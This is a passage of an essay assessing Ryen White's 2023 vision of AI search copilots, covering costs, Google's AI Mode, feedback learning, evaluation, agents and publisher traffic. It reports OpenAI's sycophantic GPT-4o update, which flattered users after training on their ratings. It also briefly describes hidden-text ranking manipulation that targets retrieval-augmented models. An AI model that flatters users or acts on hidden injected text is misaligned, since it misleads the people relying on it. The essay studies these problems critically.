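The number of query reformulations is a rough guide to a task's complexity. People may type many queries because the one page they need is hard to find, or only a few because they gave up. White recommended copilots for people who are struggling as well as for complex tasks, so confusing the two matters less. More seriously, the count doesn't measure the stakes. Someone may type a single query about chest pain, and a wrong answer could do great harm. Routing hard tasks to chat would also reduce the evidence that routing relies on, because the company would stop collecting query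 reformulations for those tasks.

### How the three reasons have held up

The cost of running models was a strong reason in 2023 and is now a much weaker one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 24-fold a year for one mathematics benchmark and about threefold for another.

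In the invented example, if the cost of the model fell 13-fold, a chat answer would cost about 3.7 units instead of 12. Sending everything to chat would then cost about 370 units, compared with about 127 for routing. Routing would still be cheaper because the cost of a chat answer also includes its searches, but the saving would shrink from 990 units to about 240.

Google's experience also supports this. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026, without giving a figure, that responses in AI Mode, the company's chat version of search, cost less than at any time since launch, although AI Mode had become more capable (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

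However, cheaper answers don't necessarily bring in as much money. Google's revenue from search and related advertising grew by 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Google, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026), 17 percent in the second, and 12 percent in the third (Huamani, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, 2026). Google partly attributed the slowdown to lower earnings from AI Mode (Southern, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*, 2026). A search company may therefore still have a financial reason to keep results pages, but that reason now has more to do with advertising revenue than with computing costs.

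White's point about unfamiliarity has held up worst. Mohan (2026) reports in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* that Google's AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users a year after its US launch, and that its average query was three times as long as one in ordinary search. Queries about planning were growing faster than AI Mode queries overall, which fits White's expectation that people would bring harder tasks to chat as they got used to it. But Google has also steered people to AI Mode. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that in August Google began showing some AI Overviews fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions that leads into AI Mode. High usage therefore shows that people can use conversational search, but not that they would all choose it.

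The third reason, that search already does many jobs well, is harder to test. White later wrote in *Answer Engines Redefine Search*, in Communications of the ACM, that human use of search engines "may have reached its peak" because AI agents increasingly read the results instead. But Pichai said in October 2026 that Google's queries were growing faster than at any time in the previous five years. Google credits AI Mode with part of that growth, so the total doesn't show whether people are using results pages more or less.

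Another reason to keep results pages, however good the answers are, is that a list of documents makes it easy to compare who wrote each source, when, and in what context. William Hersh, who works on biomedical search, argued at a 2024 workshop that many users want to know these things (Azzopardi, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *Report on The Search Futures Workshop at ECIR 2024*).

Google now combines the two forms of search much as White proposed. In July 2026 Pichai described AI Overviews and AI Mode as a single experience. In November Google turned the AI Mode button on its home page into a switch between search and chat (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). But the company has not settled on one design. Steele (2026) reports in *Google spent months pushing AI mode* that earlier that month a user came across a version of Google Search without AI Mode. It was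 unclear whether Google was saving money on unprofitable users or considering a return to plainer search.

### Learning from people's approval

The abstract's list of research problems begins with using human feedback to align answers with what users want. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means, more broadly, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems are very capable and hard to supervise. Search and AI safety research share some methods, including training models on human ratings.

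In the article, White suggested learning from likes and dislikes and from the conversation itself, for example when a searcher thanks the copilot. Search engines have long used clicks in a similar way to improve their rankings.

Users' approval can mislead developers, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release partly because users in a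 small trial seemed to like the model.

White had warned of a similar danger, that copilots might favour answers that fit what searchers already believe or that keep them engaged whatever the consequences. But he listed this among the biases of copilots and didn't connect it with his proposal to learn from likes.

Ratings are also a poor way to catch factual errors. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, people who saw a false AI overview were about as confident as people who saw only search results, so many of them would probably have approved of the false answer. A better measure would be whether the task worked out, for example whether the family's hotel was quiet, but a search company seldom finds out.

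Getting people to give feedback at all is also difficult. *Report on the 1st Workshop on Task Focused IR*, by Shah and White, describes a workshop that White co-organised in September 2023. Participants noted that users had no incentive to rate answers and never heard whether anyone had fixed a problem. They suggested rewards for reporting errors, leaderboards, and a record of each person's feedback. These might produce more ratings, but people would still approve answers containing errors they didn't notice.

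### Ranking pages for machines

In the article, but not the abstract, White asks whether models need their own ranking. He went further in later remarks in *Communications of the ACM*, saying that search engines traditionally show ten links because people can't read hundreds of pages, whereas a model could process thousands or even millions of documents without needing them in order.

Early experiments gave reason to doubt that order stops mattering. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues found that highly ranked pages that didn't contain the answer made a model's answers worse, and that adding random documents sometimes improved them. Nearly relevant pages can apparently mislead a model more than unrelated ones. Newer models may cope better, but reading thousands of pages for every request would still be expensive.

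At the 2024 workshop, Panagiotis Eustratiadis, Yongkang Li and Evangelos Kanoulas discussed how someone could manipulate rankings with text that machines can read but people can't see, such as tiny type or text in the same colour as the background. They expected attackers to add new pages to a collection more often than alter existing ones. They also pointed out that RAG depends heavily on the top results being accurate and relevant.

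One way to evaluate ranking for machines is to measure how the results affect the machine's performance. In *From Intent to Improvement*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for datasets used to train models. They compared search systems on 200 queries with nearly 25,000 relevance judgments. They then trained three models on the top five datasets from each system and tested them on mathematics, programming and medicine. Their own system ranked first on the relevance judgments and produced the most accurate models in all three subjects.

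In this case the relevance judgments and the direct test produced the same winner, so the two kinds of ranking may be similar. But the result is about training data, and a model that reads pages to answer a question may need something different. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of 14 million queries in which searches by AI agents differed markedly from ordinary web searches. That is a reason to test rankings on the queries agents write.

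### Evaluating the new systems

IR researchers have traditionally tested search systems on a fixed set of documents and queries, with relevance judgments of how well each document answers each query. Other researchers can repeat the test and compare their scores. A copilot is harder to test because it may answer the same question differently each time, and its answers depend on the conversation and on what the search engine finds that day.

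White's abstract lists repeatability among the problems of evaluation. In the article, he added that measures should cover the whole task, including whether people succeed, how much effort they need and how satisfied they are. One way to make results more repeatable is to give the model less freedom. In the dataset search system, Chen and colleagues have a model plan the search and assess the candidates, while ordinary code does the retrieval and part of the scoring. They accept some loss of flexibility in exchange for repeatability.

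White also proposed using foundation models as simulated searchers, which type queries and react to results in place of people. He had worked on simpler simulations by 2005. Participants in the 2023 workshop hoped that the new models would make simulations more realistic and more diverse. But a good simulation has to reflect the gaps in a person's knowledge. It is hard for a model that has read about booking museum tickets many times to imitate the first-time visitor who doesn't think to do it. A simulation that searches too expertly would make a search system seem better than it is.

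Using models to write relevance judgments has been more controversial. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) that a model could label results about as accurately as human judges, and that Bing was already using such labels on a large scale. Negar Arabzadeh told the 2024 workshop that models' labels were competitive in quality, but that researchers were still examining their reliability and that people should keep checking them.

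Ian Soboroff made a more basic objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). If a model's labels define the right answers, a better system loses points wherever it corrects the model's mistakes, so the test can't show that it is better. A system that ranks results with the same model will also score higher than it should. Models have improved since 2023, which strengthens the argument from accuracy but doesn't resolve Soboroff's objection. White's own proposal was fairly modest. He wrote that models could "assist with" relevance judgments, for instance by explaining a result to the human judge.

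### From answering to acting

In 2025 White returned to his proposal that search systems should carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *From Search Engines to Action Engines*, by Nath, White and colleagues, describes task completion as the next frontier in access to information.

Other researchers have tried to define the problem mathematically. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic Information Retrieval*, argue that a search system should help a person reach a desired "information state". For a traveller, this includes what they have learned and also whether they have booked the flight and the hotel. The aim is to find the best policy π, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action:

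max over π of E[ r(s*, τ) ]

Here s* is the state the user wants, τ is the sequence of states and actions on the way, and r is a score for how well that sequence achieves s*. E is the average over the sequences the policy could produce. Ordinary search is a special case in which the state is a list of retrieved items and the agent can only select items from a fixed collection.

This definition makes task completion comparable with search, but much of the difficulty remains in s* and r. A parent who asks for a quiet hotel may not think to mention a fear of lifts, so an agent could meet every stated condition and still book the wrong room. A wrong booking can also cost money, which a poor answer usually doesn't. Someone also has to build the scoring method, and one that only checks whether the agent made a booking would miss the mistake.

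By July 2026, Google was adding agents to Search, Pichai said, but he didn't report how often they complete tasks correctly. He also mentioned "personal intelligence" in Search, which resembles White's proposal for personal agents that use people's own data to answer questions such as where to go for lunch.

### Clicks and payment for publishers

A copilot that answers from other people's web pages can draw visitors away from those pages, a problem White raised in the article but not in the abstract. If fewer people visit websites, their owners may publish less, and future models will have less to learn from. White hoped citations would send readers back to the sources, and he saw new opportunities for advertising inside conversations.

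So far, few readers follow the links. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, 2025). On results pages with an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent on pages without one. They clicked a link in the summary itself in only 1 percent of visits. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of question that produce them. But 1 percent is much too low for citations to be making up for lost clicks.

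Chat systems outside Google sent even fewer readers. In the first quarter of 2025, AI search engines accounted for 0.04 percent of publishers' visits from other sites, while Google's traditional search accounted for 85 percent, according to TollBit data cited by Communications of the ACM. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access. The use of AI search has also grown a lot since that quarter.

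Google says its AI features now send billions of clicks to websites every week. Nobody can tell whether publishers are gaining or losing without knowing how many clicks the same searches would have produced before. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* notes that more queries on Google don't necessarily mean more visits to websites.

Some publishers have sought payment instead of clicks. The Atlantic has an agreement with OpenAI, and The New York Times has licensed its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI and Microsoft. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, says AI applications may open articles tens of thousands of times a day, compared with perhaps 1,000 visits by Google's indexing software. Charging for each visit would pay publishers even if nobody came to the site. It would also make every chat answer more expensive, which would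 make White's argument about cost somewhat stronger again.

### Two workshops

The workshop that White organised with Chirag Shah took place at Microsoft in Redmond on 28 and 29 September 2023, two months after the keynote. It didn't result from the talk, because they had first planned it in 2020 and postponed it during the pandemic. Nearly 50 people attended, two-thirds of them students. They saw uses for generative AI at almost every stage of search, but they also listed places where researchers and companies should not use it. These included:

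- subjects where a mistake could seriously affect someone's health, safety or legal position;
- searches by people who know too little about a subject to judge the answer;
- questions that need a precise answer, or results that others can reproduce;
- moral decisions;
- attempts to influence groups of users without their knowledge;
- replacing the people who make the standard relevance judgments.

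The advice about people with little knowledge is hard to reconcile with White's case for copilots, because these people often need the most help with complex tasks. A copilot could still help them by suggesting what to look up and where, and letting them get the answers from the sources.

More than 80 people took part in the Search Futures workshop at the European Conference on Information Retrieval on 24 March 2024. The idea for the workshop came from conversations at SIGIR 2023, where one central question was whether IR was still relevant. Azzopardi and colleagues don't trace these conversations to White's keynote or any other talk, and Najork's keynote could also have prompted them.

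One contribution, by Raman Chandrasekar, compared its emphasis on finding solutions with ideas in a 2023 text by White. Chandrasekar, who had also spoken at the Redmond workshop, predicted "finding engines" that would infer what people need from their context and offer them actions to choose from. He proposed judging these engines mainly by whether people complete their tasks and are satisfied.
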